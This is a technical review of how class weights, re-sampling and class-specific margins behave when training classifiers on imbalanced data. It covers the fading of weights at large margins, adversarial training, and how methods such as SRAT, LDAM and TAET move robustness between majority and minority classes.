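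For a large margin $m$, the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ is close to $e^{-m}$. An image at distance 1 has about 148 times the loss of an image at distance 2 when $R=5$, and about $5\times10^{21}$ times the loss when $R=50$. The images nearest the boundary eventually produce almost all of the gradient, which pushes the boundary away from them. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that a linear model trained this way approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest training images. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, point out that this boundary depends only on where the training images are, so class weights cannot change it.

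Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) give a simple argument for this view in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* Weighting an image of a horse by 100 is equivalent to putting 100 copies of it in the training set. The copies are all at the same point, so the boundary that lies farthest from the nearest images doesn't move.

Before training reaches that limit, a weight does have an effect, and its size is easy to calculate. For large margins,

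$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)},$$

so a weight of $w$ has the same effect as reducing the image's logit margin by $\ln w$. Now take one cat and one horse, each at distance 1 from the midpoint between them, and move the boundary a distance $s$ towards the cat. With a weight of $w$ on the horse, the total loss is about

$$e^{-R(1-s)}+w\,e^{-R(1+s)},$$

which is smallest when

$$2s=\frac{\ln w}{R}.$$

The left side is the difference between the horse's distance from the boundary and the cat's. For $w=100$, this difference is about 0.92 at $R=5$ and 0.09 at $R=50$, and the boundary moves by half that amount. The horse is therefore 1.46 from the boundary and the cat is 0.54 from it when $R=5$, but these distances are 1.05 and 0.95 when $R=50$.

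The shift stays at $\tfrac12\ln 100\approx2.3$ logits however long training lasts. It matters less over time because a growing $R$ increases the logit margins of all images, so fewer margins are close enough to zero for the shift to change the prediction.

The same reasoning applies to some alternatives to class weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues note that offsets added to the logits, as in LDAM and logit adjustment, act like weights once margins are large, so they lose their effect without early stopping or regularisation. The focal loss is approximately $e^{-(\gamma+1)m}$ at large margins, so adding a class weight $w$ shifts the margin by only $\ln w/(\gamma+1)$.

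A boundary that doesn't depend on the class weights can still be biased towards the larger class. Suppose horses and cats follow normal distributions with means of −5 and +5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the training set has 50 horses and 5,000 cats. Because a larger sample contains more extreme examples, the cat nearest the horses lies on average about 3.7 from its class mean, while the horse nearest the cats lies only about 2.2 from its own. The maximum-margin boundary is midway between them, at about −0.7, closer to the typical horse than the typical cat. No fixed weight corrects this in the long run. In a high-dimensional model with severe imbalance, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin classifier has an error rate of at least one in eight on a balanced test.

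### Tests on real networks

Byrd and Lipton examined whether the effect of class weights also fades in deep networks, whose boundaries are curved. In their main experiment, they trained a small convolutional network to distinguish 5,000 cats from 5,000 dogs in CIFAR-10, using no regularisation and 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). They tried 17 class weightings, from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs, and ran each from nine random starting points.

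Early in training, the share of test images that a network labelled as dogs depended strongly on the weights. The differences then faded, and by the end of training the share showed no clear relationship to the weights. On average, 82% of the 17 weight settings agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weights but different random starts. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first uses a majority vote over nine networks for each setting, which removes some random variation. Still, changing the weights seems to have affected predictions about as little as changing the random start.

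The pattern held for cars and trucks, with a different optimiser, and after Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training images. It also held for BERT, a language model they trained to recognise paraphrases. But the effect of the weights faded slowly. Engineers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, while the networks with the most extreme weights needed more than 100 to settle. In all the experiments, the boundaries began to converge only long after the network had classified every training example correctly.

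Most of these tests used classes of equal size. When Byrd and Lipton removed some images of one class and reduced the weight of the other to compensate, the network still assigned too many test images to the larger class.

In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated much of this work. On two-dimensional data that a straight line could separate, both logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer approached the maximum-margin boundary, whether the class weights were 10 to 1, equal or 1 to 10. On "moons", two interlocking crescents that no straight line can separate, the logistic regression's boundary still depended on the weights after 10,000 epochs. The network separated the crescents completely with every set of weights.

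Vo trained convolutional networks to classify cats and dogs, using class weights of up to 128 to 1, and the networks converged after about 230 epochs. When one class had up to 16 times as many images as the other, weighting did not correct the imbalance.

One of Vo's results is an exception. With ten times as many examples of one crescent as of the other, weighting made the small network as accurate as it had been on balanced data. The learning rate was very low, about 0.0001, and at some stages of training the network put the entire plane in one class. The weights may therefore have helped because the network was still far from the long-run limit, though Vo does not test this explanation.

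### What weights still change in finite training

How quickly the weights fade is the subject of Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. For a linear model on separable data, they bound the gap between the model's direction after $t$ steps and the maximum-margin direction $\theta^*$:

$$\left\|\frac{\theta_t}{\|\theta_t\|}-\theta^*\right\|\;\lesssim\;\frac{\log n+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\|w)+M}{\gamma^*\log t}.$$

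Here $n$ is the number of examples, $\gamma^*$ is the largest possible margin and $M$ is a limit on the size of the weights. The vector $p^*$ gives each training example's share in determining the maximum-margin boundary, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the weights are from those shares. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect how fast training converges but not which boundary it converges to.

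The denominator grows so slowly that halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. If real training is anywhere near this slow, a class weight could still have a noticeable effect on the boundary when training ends.

Training is fastest when the weights are large on examples close to the boundary. Class weights only crudely approximate this because they give every horse the same weight, whether it is easy or difficult to classify.

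Xu, Ye and Ruan prove a related result for neural networks. It concerns the normalised margin, the smallest logit margin on the training set after the parameters are rescaled to length 1. As a penalty on parameter size shrinks to zero, this margin approaches the same maximum for any fixed positive class weights. The proof requires that the network can separate its training data and that multiplying its parameters by a constant multiplies its outputs by a power of that constant.

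This is weaker than the linear result. In a linear model, the normalised margin is a distance in input space, but in a deep network that distance also depends on how quickly the logits change with the image, so two networks with equal normalised margins could require perturbations of different sizes to change their predictions.

Xu, Ye and Ruan also explain how weights can matter when the training sample is limited and its class proportions differ from those at test time. Their bound on test error has one term for training examples with small margins, where an example counts for more if examples like it are more common at test time. Another term grows as the margin shrinks and as the training and test data become less alike. Within a limited number of training steps, a large weight on an example tends to push the boundary away from it, so weights that match the change in proportions can reduce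 the bound. In their simulation with a small network and unequal crescent-shaped classes, class weights strongly affected test error.

### When weights keep their effect

Early stopping is the simplest exception, since it ends training while $R$ is still small. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues trained networks on ten times as many cats as dogs and tested them on equal numbers. With inverse-frequency weights, accuracy was 57.8% at the end of training but 62.5% at the best point during training. They don't report an early-stopped result without weights, so some of the gain may have come from early stopping alone.

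L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, also limits $R$, so the ratio $\ln w/R$ settles above zero. Byrd and Lipton confirmed that weights kept some influence under this penalty. They also noted a drawback, which is that the strength of the class correction depends on a setting that engineers choose for other reasons. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not limit $R$ and did not restore the weights' influence. In Vo's experiments, L2 regularisation made weights matter when the classes were the same size but did not help them correct an imbalance.

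The effect of batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers to a standard range, is harder to explain. Byrd and Lipton trained residual networks, a common design for image classification, and found that the class weights still influenced predictions after 1,000 epochs. The influence disappeared when they removed batch normalisation. They suspected an unknown mechanism, because the final layer's parameters still grew large. Many image classifiers use both batch normalisation and L2 regularisation, so these exceptions are common in practice.

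Weights also have a lasting effect on data that the model cannot separate, such as the overlapping bell curves in the earlier sections. For linear models, Xu, Ye and Ruan split the training set into a part that a linear boundary can separate and a remainder that it cannot. On the remainder, the weights determine a unique finite solution, which shifts the final boundary much as a change of intercept would. Networks that separate their training data poorly should be sensitive to weights for similar reasons, and Wang and colleagues offer this explanation for the strong effect of weights in adversarial training.

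The remaining exception is a change to the loss itself. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues trace the problem to the exponential decay of cross-entropy at large margins, and replace it with a loss that decays as a power of the margin:

$$\ell(m)=\frac{1}{\big(m-(\beta-1)\big)^{\alpha}}\qquad\text{for } m\ge\beta.$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the rate of decay and the point where it begins. Below $\beta$, the loss can take an ordinary form such as the logistic one. In the two-image example with $\beta=1$, the best boundary satisfies

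$$\frac{\text{horse's distance}}{\text{cat's distance}}=w^{1/(\alpha+1)},$$

and $R$ cancels out. With $w=100$ and $\alpha=2$, the horse's distance is 1.65 and the cat's is 0.35, however long training continues.

The table gives the accuracy of their networks on the balanced cat-and-dog test, after training well past the point where they fit every training image. The polynomial loss in these runs has $\alpha=1$.

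| Loss | No weights | Inverse-frequency weights | Those weights to the power 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 60.5% | 57.8% | 57.4% |
| Polynomial tail | 56.4% | 60.4% | 63.0% |

Larger weights helped only with the polynomial loss, which reached 67.3% with further tuning, close to the 66.9% of a logit-adjusted loss with $\tau=3$. The logit-adjusted result is compatible with the claim that offsets fade. For classes in a ratio of 10 to 1, an offset this strong is equivalent at large margins to a weight ratio of a million, so it should take much longer to lose its effect. All of these accuracies are on clean images.

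### Why re-sampling can behave differently

Over-sampling, which here shows the network each horse 100 times as often, adds no new images, so in the long run it should lead to the same maximum-margin boundary as weighting. Under-sampling can lead to a different boundary because it removes images, including some that may have determined the original one. In the example with 50 horses and 5,000 cats, keeping only 50 random cats would move the expected boundary from −0.7 to 0. Byrd and Lipton also saw a clear change in predictions when they removed training images.

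Over-sampling and weighting can also differ before the long-run limit, because engineers train on small random batches. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows that both methods have the same average gradient, but weighting can make it much noisier. With 100 cats for every horse, about 85% of random batches of 16 contain no horses. When a horse does appear, weighting counts its gradient 100 times as much as a cat's, whereas over-sampling needs no such large weights.

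This noise can push training away from a good solution. An and colleagues studied a loss with two minima, where the better minimum depended on a group that made up 60% of the population but only 10% of the sample. Weighted training started close to the better minimum and jumped to the worse one within a few steps, while re-sampled training stayed near the better one. They also derived the learning rate above which training near the better minimum becomes unstable. If the groups should count almost equally but differ 100-fold in sample size, this limit is about 0.04 for weighting and 2 for re-sampling.

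That loss is much simpler than a neural network's, and re-sampling does not always give the highest accuracy in practice. In the cat-and-dog experiment, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues measured 58.5% accuracy with under-sampling, 57.8% with weights and 60.5% with neither. On a set of face photographs with four unequal groups, under-sampling raised accuracy for the worst group from 43.1% to 72.1%, while weights made no difference.

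### The prediction for brittleness and the missing experiment

If an ordinary network with fixed positive class weights fits all its training data and continues training for long enough, the weights should hardly change the size of perturbation an attacker needs. As a rough estimate from the two-image formula, with a weight of 100 and typical logit margins of 20 for the nearest training images, the distance to the boundary would increase by about 12% for horses and decrease by as much for cats. Tran and colleagues found higher boundary error in ordinary networks with a fairness penalty, but that penalty can amount to a negative weight on the stronger groups, which this theory excludes.

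Several experiments come close to testing the prediction. Wang and colleagues applied weight ratios from 1:1 to 200:1 in ordinary training on 5,000 cats and 50 horses. Accuracy on horses rose and accuracy on cats fell only slightly. The small loss for cats fits the theory, but the gain for horses shows that the weights still had an effect. Wang and colleagues report only clean-image accuracy for the ordinarily trained networks.

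In *Trade-off Between Accuracy, Robustness, and Fairness of Deep Classifiers*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues used class weights in ordinary training on the balanced CIFAR-10 dataset, raising a class's weight whenever its accuracy fell below average. In one network, accuracy on the worst class rose from 86.2% to 87.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.8% to 90.3%. Weights can evidently affect a standard network, but these changed throughout training, so they do not cleanly test a theory about fixed weights. The researchers attacked only their adversarially trained networks, not these standard ones.

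Other studies attack models trained on unequal classes but do not isolate the effect of correcting the imbalance in ordinary training. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), a study of attacks that transfer from one model to another, varied the class proportions and found that minority-class images tended to need smaller perturbations. In *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020), over-sampling raised a malware classifier's macro F1, a score that counts every class equally, from 56.2% to 58.9% under attack, but that classifier had also trained on perturbed inputs.

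No published study seems to have run the central experiment, which is to train ordinary networks on classes of unequal size, with and without inverse-frequency weights, re-sampling or the focal loss, and then measure the smallest successful perturbation for each class. Robust accuracy at the usual limit of 8/255 would be a poor measure, because an ordinary network can fail on every image at that limit with or without weights. A useful test would also need to measure the networks at several stages of training, with and without batch normalisation and L2 regularisation, because in theory the effect of the weights differs in each case.

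## The view that reweighting moves robustness from majority to minority classes

Class weights may have little effect on a network that fits its training data, but adversarially trained networks often separate their classes poorly. In these networks, upweighting the rare classes can make them much more robust, but losses on the common classes can offset much of that gain. On this view, reweighting makes a model less brittle on rare classes and more brittle on common ones. Average robustness can rise or fall, depending on which change is larger.

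### Minority classes are easier to attack before any correction

An unweighted boundary tends to lie closer to the smaller class, so smaller perturbations should be enough to get images from that class misclassified. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* gives evidence of this under ordinary training. The researchers collected web images for three tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. In the most uneven version, the minority class (bikes, cats or men) had 875 training images and the other class had 3,500, a 20/80 split.

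They then ran transfer attacks, in which an attacker computes perturbations on its own surrogate model and uses them against a victim model it cannot inspect. Half of the attacked images came from each class. They used only images that the model had classified correctly, so errors on unperturbed images should explain little of the difference between classes.

The results by class for men and women come from the attack that transferred best. When the victim model was trained on the 20/80 split, attacks on minority images worked whatever the surrogate's class balance. Making a majority image pass for a minority one was very difficult. In the experiments on cats and dogs, minority images also needed smaller perturbations. The class results appear only as graphs, and the attacks could change pixel values by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual limit of 8/255. None of the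 experiments used class weights, so they show only how robustness differs between classes in an uncorrected model.

Even before any reweighting, adversarial training widens the accuracy gap between majority and minority classes. Wang and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 images from each of the first five CIFAR-10 classes and 50 from each of the other five, then tested them on equal numbers of images from each class. On unattacked images, accuracy was about twice as high for the large classes as for the small ones after ordinary training, and 16 times as high after adversarial training. The ordinary network recognised about 40% of frogs and 60% of trucks, both small classes, while the adversarially trained one recognised none of either.

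*Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports that tail classes can be less robust after adversarial training than after ordinary training.

### The horse-and-cat experiment

To test whether weights could fix this, Wang and colleagues also ran their experiment with adversarial training on 5,000 cat images and 50 horse images, using the same weight ratios, from 1:1 to 200:1 in favour of horses. The table gives approximate results for attacks limited to 8/255.

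| | Horses | Cats | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, weights 1:1 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Clean accuracy, weights 150:1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy, weights 1:1 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Robust accuracy, weights 150:1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Without extra weight on horses, the network classified every image as a cat. A weight of 150 raised robust accuracy for horses by about 50 percentage points and lowered it for cats by about as much. At 200:1, robust accuracy was lower for cats than for horses, and overall robust accuracy fell. Wang and colleagues saw similar patterns for cars and trucks, birds and frogs, and dogs and deer.

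This is almost entirely a transfer of robustness from the majority class to the minority class. The result is also poor in absolute terms, because a model that outputs "cat" for every image also has an average robust accuracy of 50%. The weight made the network fairer under attack and somewhat more accurate on clean images, but no more robust on average.

With ordinary training, the same weights reduce clean accuracy on cats only slightly. Wang and colleagues did not attack those networks, so the comparison does not show whether weights also move robustness between classes under ordinary training.

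### Why poor separation makes weights costly

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each kind of training separates the classes. They plotted the features that each network computes just before its final layer, using t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions that is designed to keep neighbours together. The ordinary network's features formed a distinct group for each class, while the adversarially trained network's groups overlapped.

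If the classes are well separated, the boundary can lie in the gap between them, and the maximum-margin argument suggests that class weights eventually stop affecting its position. If the classes overlap, any boundary passes through a region dense with images, so moving it even slightly changes many predictions.

Their first result, Lemma 3.1, concerns two normally distributed classes with the same spread. Reweighting slides the best linear boundary towards the majority class without turning it. In one dimension, with class means at $-\eta$ for horses and $+\eta$ for cats and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the boundary is at

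$$b=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\eta}\ln\frac{\rho}{K},$$

where $K$ is again the ratio of class sizes and $\rho$ the weight on horses. The earlier example used $\eta=\sigma=1$. A given weight moves the boundary further when the classes are more spread out or closer together.

The published formula for $d$ dimensions has an extra factor of $d$, which appears to be a mistake. The formula describes a threshold on the sum of $d$ independent coordinates, and the proof uses $d\sigma$ as the standard deviation of that sum. The variances of independent coordinates add, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt d\,\sigma$. Correcting this removes the extra factor and gives the one-dimensional formula.

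The theorems still hold after this correction, but they need one qualification. Wang and colleagues define separability as $\eta/\sigma^2$, which depends on the units of the inputs. The proofs compare classes with the same means and different spreads, so it is safest to read the results as applying to that comparison.

Theorem 3.1 says that, without weights and with a large enough imbalance, the gap between the two classes' error rates is wider when the classes are harder to separate. Theorem 3.2 is about the cost of closing that gap. Raising the weight on the minority from 1 to $K$ increases the majority's error rate by more when the separation is poor. The formula gives these error rates for means of −1 and +1 and $K=100$:

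| Standard deviation | Horses, weight 1 → 100 | Cats, weight 1 → 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.8% → 2.3% | 0.1% → 2.3% |
| 1 | 90.4% → 15.9% | 0.05% → 15.9% |
| 2 | 100% → 30.9% | 0% → 30.9% |

The same model may explain why adversarial training hurts small classes so much. An attack brings the class means closer together, so $\eta-\epsilon$ replaces $\eta$ in the formula for the boundary that minimises robust error. With $\eta=\sigma=1$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the unweighted boundary moves from −2.30 to −4.61, and the share of clean horses on the correct side falls from about 10% to 0.02%. *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training* (2023) also proves that, for two normally distributed classes with equal spread and unequal size, standard adversarial training widens the gap and hurts the smaller class.

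The theory does not fully explain the horse-and-cat experiment. In every row of the table, the weight reduces horses' errors by more than it increases cats' errors, so the average improves, but the average robust accuracy of the real networks did not improve. In the model, two classes of equal spread can both be stuck at 50% accuracy under attack only if the attack closes the whole distance between their means. A likely reason for the difference is that almost nothing the network learned about horses from 50 photographs survives an attack. The lemma leaves out this problem because it assumes that the classifier knows both distributions exactly.

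### Ten classes and milder imbalance

Wang and colleagues also applied effective-number weights to adversarial training on all ten classes. They report average robust accuracy for the five smaller classes and for all ten, and the majority figures below are calculated from those two averages. The "two sizes" datasets have five large classes and five small ones. In the "graded" datasets, class size falls steadily from the largest to the smallest. The attack was PGD with 20 steps. Each cell shows the result for plain adversarial training, followed by the result for the reweighted version.

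| Training data | Minority classes | Majority classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two sizes, 10 to 1 | 14.2% → 42.2% | 59.7% → 40.5% | 37.0% → 41.3% |
| CIFAR-10, two sizes, 100 to 1 | 1.6% → 10.3% | 59.2% → 40.8% | 30.4% → 25.6% |
| CIFAR-10, graded, 10 to 1 | 26.8% → 41.7% | 49.1% → 40.4% | 37.9% → 41.0% |
| CIFAR-10, graded, 100 to 1 | 6.2% → 26.5% | 47.7% → 31.5% | 26.9% → 29.0% |
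| SVHN, two sizes, 10 to 1 | 22.1% → 21.7% | 53.2% → 53.1% | 37.6% → 37.4% |
| SVHN, two sizes, 100 to 1 | 5.0% → 5.3% | 54.1% → 53.8% | 29.6% → 29.5% |

On CIFAR-10, reweighting moved robustness from the majority to the minority classes in all four cases, but average robustness rose in three of them. The exception was the most imbalanced dataset, where five classes had only 50 images each. The majority classes lost about as much robustness there as they did when the small classes had 500 images each, while the minority classes gained less than a third as much. The near-even exchange between cats and horses, which also involved 50 images, is therefore probably a poor guide to milder imbalance.

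The SVHN results are harder to reconcile with this view. Adversarial training left a wide gap between classes there too, but reweighting hardly changed it. House numbers may be easier to separate than animals and vehicles, in which case the effect of the weights could have faded as it does in ordinary networks. Wang and colleagues do not test this explanation.

### SRAT and more separable features

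If poor separation makes weights costly, then improving it should make them cheaper. Separable Reweighted Adversarial Training, or SRAT, adds a term to the training loss for this purpose. For an adversarial image $i$ with features $h_i$, the term is

$$L_{\text{sep}}=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{h_i\cdot h_p/T}}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}e^{h_i\cdot h_a/T}}.$$

$P(i)$ contains the images of the same class as $i$, $A(i)$ contains all images except $i$, and $T$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near features from far ones. The loss is low when an image's features resemble those of its own class more than those of other classes. SRAT applies class weights only after the first 160 of 200 epochs, so that the network can form good features first.

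The fairest comparison for SRAT is with the same delayed weights and no separation term. On the harshest CIFAR-10 dataset with cross-entropy, adding the term raised minority robust accuracy from 3.4% to 11.7% and lowered the majority's from 53.3% to 48.3%. The average rose from 28.3% to 30.0%, but plain adversarial training without weights had reached 30.4%. Compared with plain training, SRAT moved about ten points of robust accuracy from the majority half of the classes to the minority half and left the average almost unchanged.

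Clean accuracy improved much more, from 47.3% with plain adversarial training to 59.1% with SRAT. The best version of SRAT used LDAM in place of cross-entropy and reached 33.5% robust accuracy overall and 18.9% on the minority classes. LDAM with delayed weights but no separation term reached 31.4% overall and 16.3% on the minority classes, so most of the minority classes' improvement over plain training did not depend on that term.

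Wang and colleagues also varied the weight on the small classes from 10 to 200 in SRAT. Clean accuracy rose with the weight, but robust accuracy stayed flat with LDAM and fell slightly with cross-entropy and the focal loss. Better-separated features seem to have reduced the damage from large weights.

### Weights on classes of equal size

Robustness can move between classes even when they are the same size. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, used weights to help the weakest classes in the balanced CIFAR-10 dataset. All weights started at 1. After each epoch, a class's weight rose by 0.05 if its accuracy was below average and fell by 0.05 if it was above.

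With adversarial training, robust accuracy on cats, the most vulnerable class, rose by about 7 points, but overall robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%. The other nine classes must therefore have lost about 10 points each on average, far more in total than cats gained.

The rule might be partly responsible. As printed, it has no lower limit, so a class that stayed above average for more than 20 epochs would have a negative weight, as strong groups can under Tran and colleagues' fairness penalty. But in a follow-up study, Benz and colleagues kept the weights positive by multiplying them by a factor close to 1 instead of adding to them, and the loss was about the same. In one network, robust accuracy for the worst class rose from 16.3% to 27.0%, but it fell from 65.8% to 51.8% for the best class and from 47.8% to 39.2% on average. In a wider network, the worst class gained only 3.4 points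 and the average fell by 9.5.

These losses are much larger than the one- or two-point change in average robust error that Xu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. Benz and colleagues adjusted weights by clean accuracy alone, whereas Xu and colleagues weighted boundary error separately and tolerated small differences between classes. Either difference could explain the gap, but neither group tested the other's rule.

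The 2020 study also weakens the contrast between ordinary and adversarial training. Benz and colleagues trained ordinary networks with a fixed weight on cats and a weight of 1 on every other class. A weight of 20 raised clean accuracy on cats only from 83.7% to 84.6%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 89.1%. A weight of 100 raised accuracy on cats to 97.0%, but overall accuracy fell to 60.9%. Large weights can evidently cause a severe transfer of accuracy between classes in ordinary networks too, at least on clean images.

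### Weights inside the attack

Another option is to change the adversarial images instead of how much each one counts. *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training* (Li, Xu and Zhang, 2023) reports that a network adversarially trained on long-tailed CIFAR-10 mistook most of the perturbed images for head classes. The paper's method, REAT, counts how many perturbed images the network assigned to each class in the previous epoch. It then gives each class a weight based on the effective number for that count, and multiplies the loss that the attack tries to raise by this weight.

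It is not clear why this should work. The weight in the printed formula is a positive constant for each image, so, like an ordinary class weight, it should leave the perturbation unchanged. The measured effect was also small. With a 50-to-1 imbalance and balanced softmax in the update, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 31.2% (standard error 0.5 points) to 31.7% (standard error 0.3 points).

REAT's other component, which resembles SRAT's, is a penalty that pushes the features of tail classes away from those of other classes. With it, the figure reached 32.1%. Li and colleagues give numbers for the averages but show the results for each class only in graphs. The averages suggest a small net gain but don't show how much robustness moved between classes.

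Li and colleagues also tested class weights directly. Effective-number weights in the update raised clean accuracy from 51.3% to 55.3% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.7% to 28.3%. A network trained without any correction on the same total number of images, spread evenly over the ten classes, reached 37.8% under AutoAttack. Class weights therefore recovered about a twentieth of the robustness lost to imbalance, and the full REAT method with balanced softmax recovered a little under half.

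Most of the remaining gap probably comes from a shortage of rare-class images, which reweighting cannot fix. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* first trains a teacher network adversarially on a balanced dataset, and this teacher is more robust on tail classes than networks trained on the full long-tailed data.

### Methods that report gains for both groups

Some recent methods make rare classes more robust with no apparent loss on the others. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023) weights individual images instead of whole classes. On an imbalanced CIFAR-10 dataset in which the smaller classes had a fifth as many images as the larger ones, standard adversarial training left classes such as cats with almost no robustness. The new weights raised robust accuracy on the three weakest classes by about 11 points on average, and average robust accuracy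 across all classes was also higher than with standard adversarial training.

*TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest class-by-class figures. The method trains a network on clean images for 40 epochs and then on adversarial images for 60. The loss in the second stage has three parts. The first averages the losses of the classes, which amounts to inverse-frequency weighting. The second penalises differences between the class losses, and the third gives extra weight to classes that account for a large share of the total loss. The method therefore also helps a large class if its loss is high.

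The experiment used long-tailed CIFAR-10 with a 10-to-1 imbalance. The table shows robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. The figures for the five largest classes can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Adversarial training | Five smallest classes | Five largest classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 15.7% | 35.6% | 25.7% |
| Balanced softmax | 22.5% | 31.2% | 26.9% |
| TAET | 30.9% | 39.4% | 35.2% |

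Balanced softmax mostly moved robustness from the large classes, which lost 4.4 points, to the small ones, which gained 6.7. TAET improved both groups. The order did not change under AutoAttack, where the averages were 24.3%, 25.3% and 30.6%.

The size of TAET's advantage is less certain, because Wang, Guo and colleagues tested every network after its final epoch. The balanced-softmax network's robustness had peaked at around epoch 25 of 100 and then declined, which is called robust overfitting. Li and colleagues instead tested the most robust version of each network saved during training. With balanced softmax and the same imbalance ratio, they measured 38.8% robustness under AutoAttack, compared with TAET's 30.6%. They chose that version using the test set, which inflates the result, but the gap is large enough to suggest that TAET gains partly by overfitting less. On DermaMNIST, a set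 of skin images with a natural imbalance of about 59 to 1, TAET beat balanced softmax under AutoAttack by only 0.7 points.

*Taming the Long Tail* (2026) also reports higher clean and robust accuracy overall, with the largest improvements on tail classes, but its method adapts the training perturbations rather than the class weights.

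## The view that class-specific margins protect minority classes better than weights

A class-specific margin requires the network to keep a rare class's images a certain distance from the decision boundary, whereas a class weight only increases the loss for misclassifying them. Margins should therefore still protect rare classes in networks that fit their training data, where the effect of weights tends to fade.

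Researchers use the word "margin" for two things. One is the gap that the loss requires between the correct class's logit and the other logits, as in LDAM. The other is the perturbation radius in adversarial training, which engineers can set separately for each class, for example at 12/255 for horses and 8/255 for cats. The evidence that margins work better than weights is fairly good for logit gaps and mixed for radii.

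### How LDAM divides the gap between two classes

Under Cao and colleagues' $n^{-1/4}$ rule, the margin for 50 horses is 3.16 times the margin for 5,000 cats. The horses therefore get 3.16/4.16, or 76%, of the gap between the classes, and the cats get 24%.

Let $\kappa$ be the distance from the ordinary maximum-margin boundary to the nearest training image of either class, so the whole gap is $2\kappa$ wide. LDAM's ideal boundary is $1.52\kappa$ from the nearest horse and $0.48\kappa$ from the nearest cat. The nearest horse is about 50% farther from the boundary than before, but the smallest distance in the training set falls by about half. Any unequal split reduces the smallest distance, because the maximum-margin boundary already makes it as large as possible.

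LDAM makes the classifier more brittle, as judged by the training image that is easiest to perturb. The reason to accept the added brittleness is that 50 images of horses give a much poorer idea of how far their class extends than 5,000 images of cats do. With $\kappa=1$, the quantity in Cao and colleagues' bound on the balanced error is 0.156 for an even split of the margin and 0.122 for LDAM's split, about a fifth lower.

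The earlier example with normally distributed classes shows how new images can benefit. Horses had a mean of −5 and cats a mean of +5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The distances below use the average position of the nearest training image in each class.

| | Maximum margin | LDAM split |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the boundary | −0.71 | 0.34 |
| Distance to the nearest training horse | 2.04 | 3.09 |
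| Distance to the nearest training cat | 2.04 | 0.98 |
| Distance to an average horse | 4.29 | 5.34 |
| Distance to an average cat | 5.71 | 4.66 |

LDAM slightly overshoots the centre here, so the cats are now the more exposed class. The nearest training cat is only half as far from the boundary as before, but the distance for the average member of whichever class is more exposed rises from 4.29 to 4.66.

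### What a logit margin changes and what it cannot

Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, work out exactly what unequal margins do to a linear classifier. They study the support vector machine, a method that finds the maximum-margin boundary, and require the minority's margin to be $\tau$ times the majority's. If $\beta$ is the parameter vector, with length 1, and $\beta_0$ is the intercept, the solution for separable data is

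$$\beta(\tau)=\beta(1),\qquad \beta_0(\tau)=\beta_0(1)+\frac{\tau-1}{\tau+1}\,\kappa.$$

Changing $\tau$ moves the boundary towards the majority class by changing only its intercept, not its direction. Setting $\tau=3.16$ shifts the boundary by $0.52\kappa$, the same as in the cat-and-horse split.

This is an important difference from class weights. On separable data, a fixed weight eventually changes neither the direction nor the intercept, whereas a required ratio of margins changes the intercept permanently. (A fixed offset added to the logits can still fade as the logits grow. The ratio cannot, because the length of $\beta$ is fixed.)

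The direction matters because it determines the two classes' total average distance from the boundary. In Lyu and colleagues' model, the classes are normally distributed around $+\mu$ and $-\mu$, and $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the learned direction and the ideal one. On new data, the average signed distance from the boundary is $\rho\|\mu\|+\beta_0$ for the minority and $\rho\|\mu\|-\beta_0$ for the majority. These add up to $2\rho\|\mu\|$, so for a given direction, a margin that increases one class's average distance reduces the other's by the same amount.

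In this model, the ratio that minimizes balanced error makes $\beta_0$ zero, which gives both classes the same error rate. The same ratio minimizes balanced robust error as long as $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\rho\|\mu\|$, because an $\ell_2$ attack of size $\epsilon$ reduces every correctly classified image's distance from the decision boundary by $\epsilon$.

No choice of margins can improve $\rho$. Even at the best margin ratio, both classes' error rates rise as the minority's share of the data shrinks. Lyu and colleagues also examine extreme imbalance in very high dimensions, where they find that the effect of margins depends on how far apart the classes are. If the classes are far enough apart, equal margins work well. If the separation is moderate, equal margins misclassify almost the whole minority class, while a suitable ratio brings both error rates close to zero. If the separation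 is weak, no ratio does better than random guessing.

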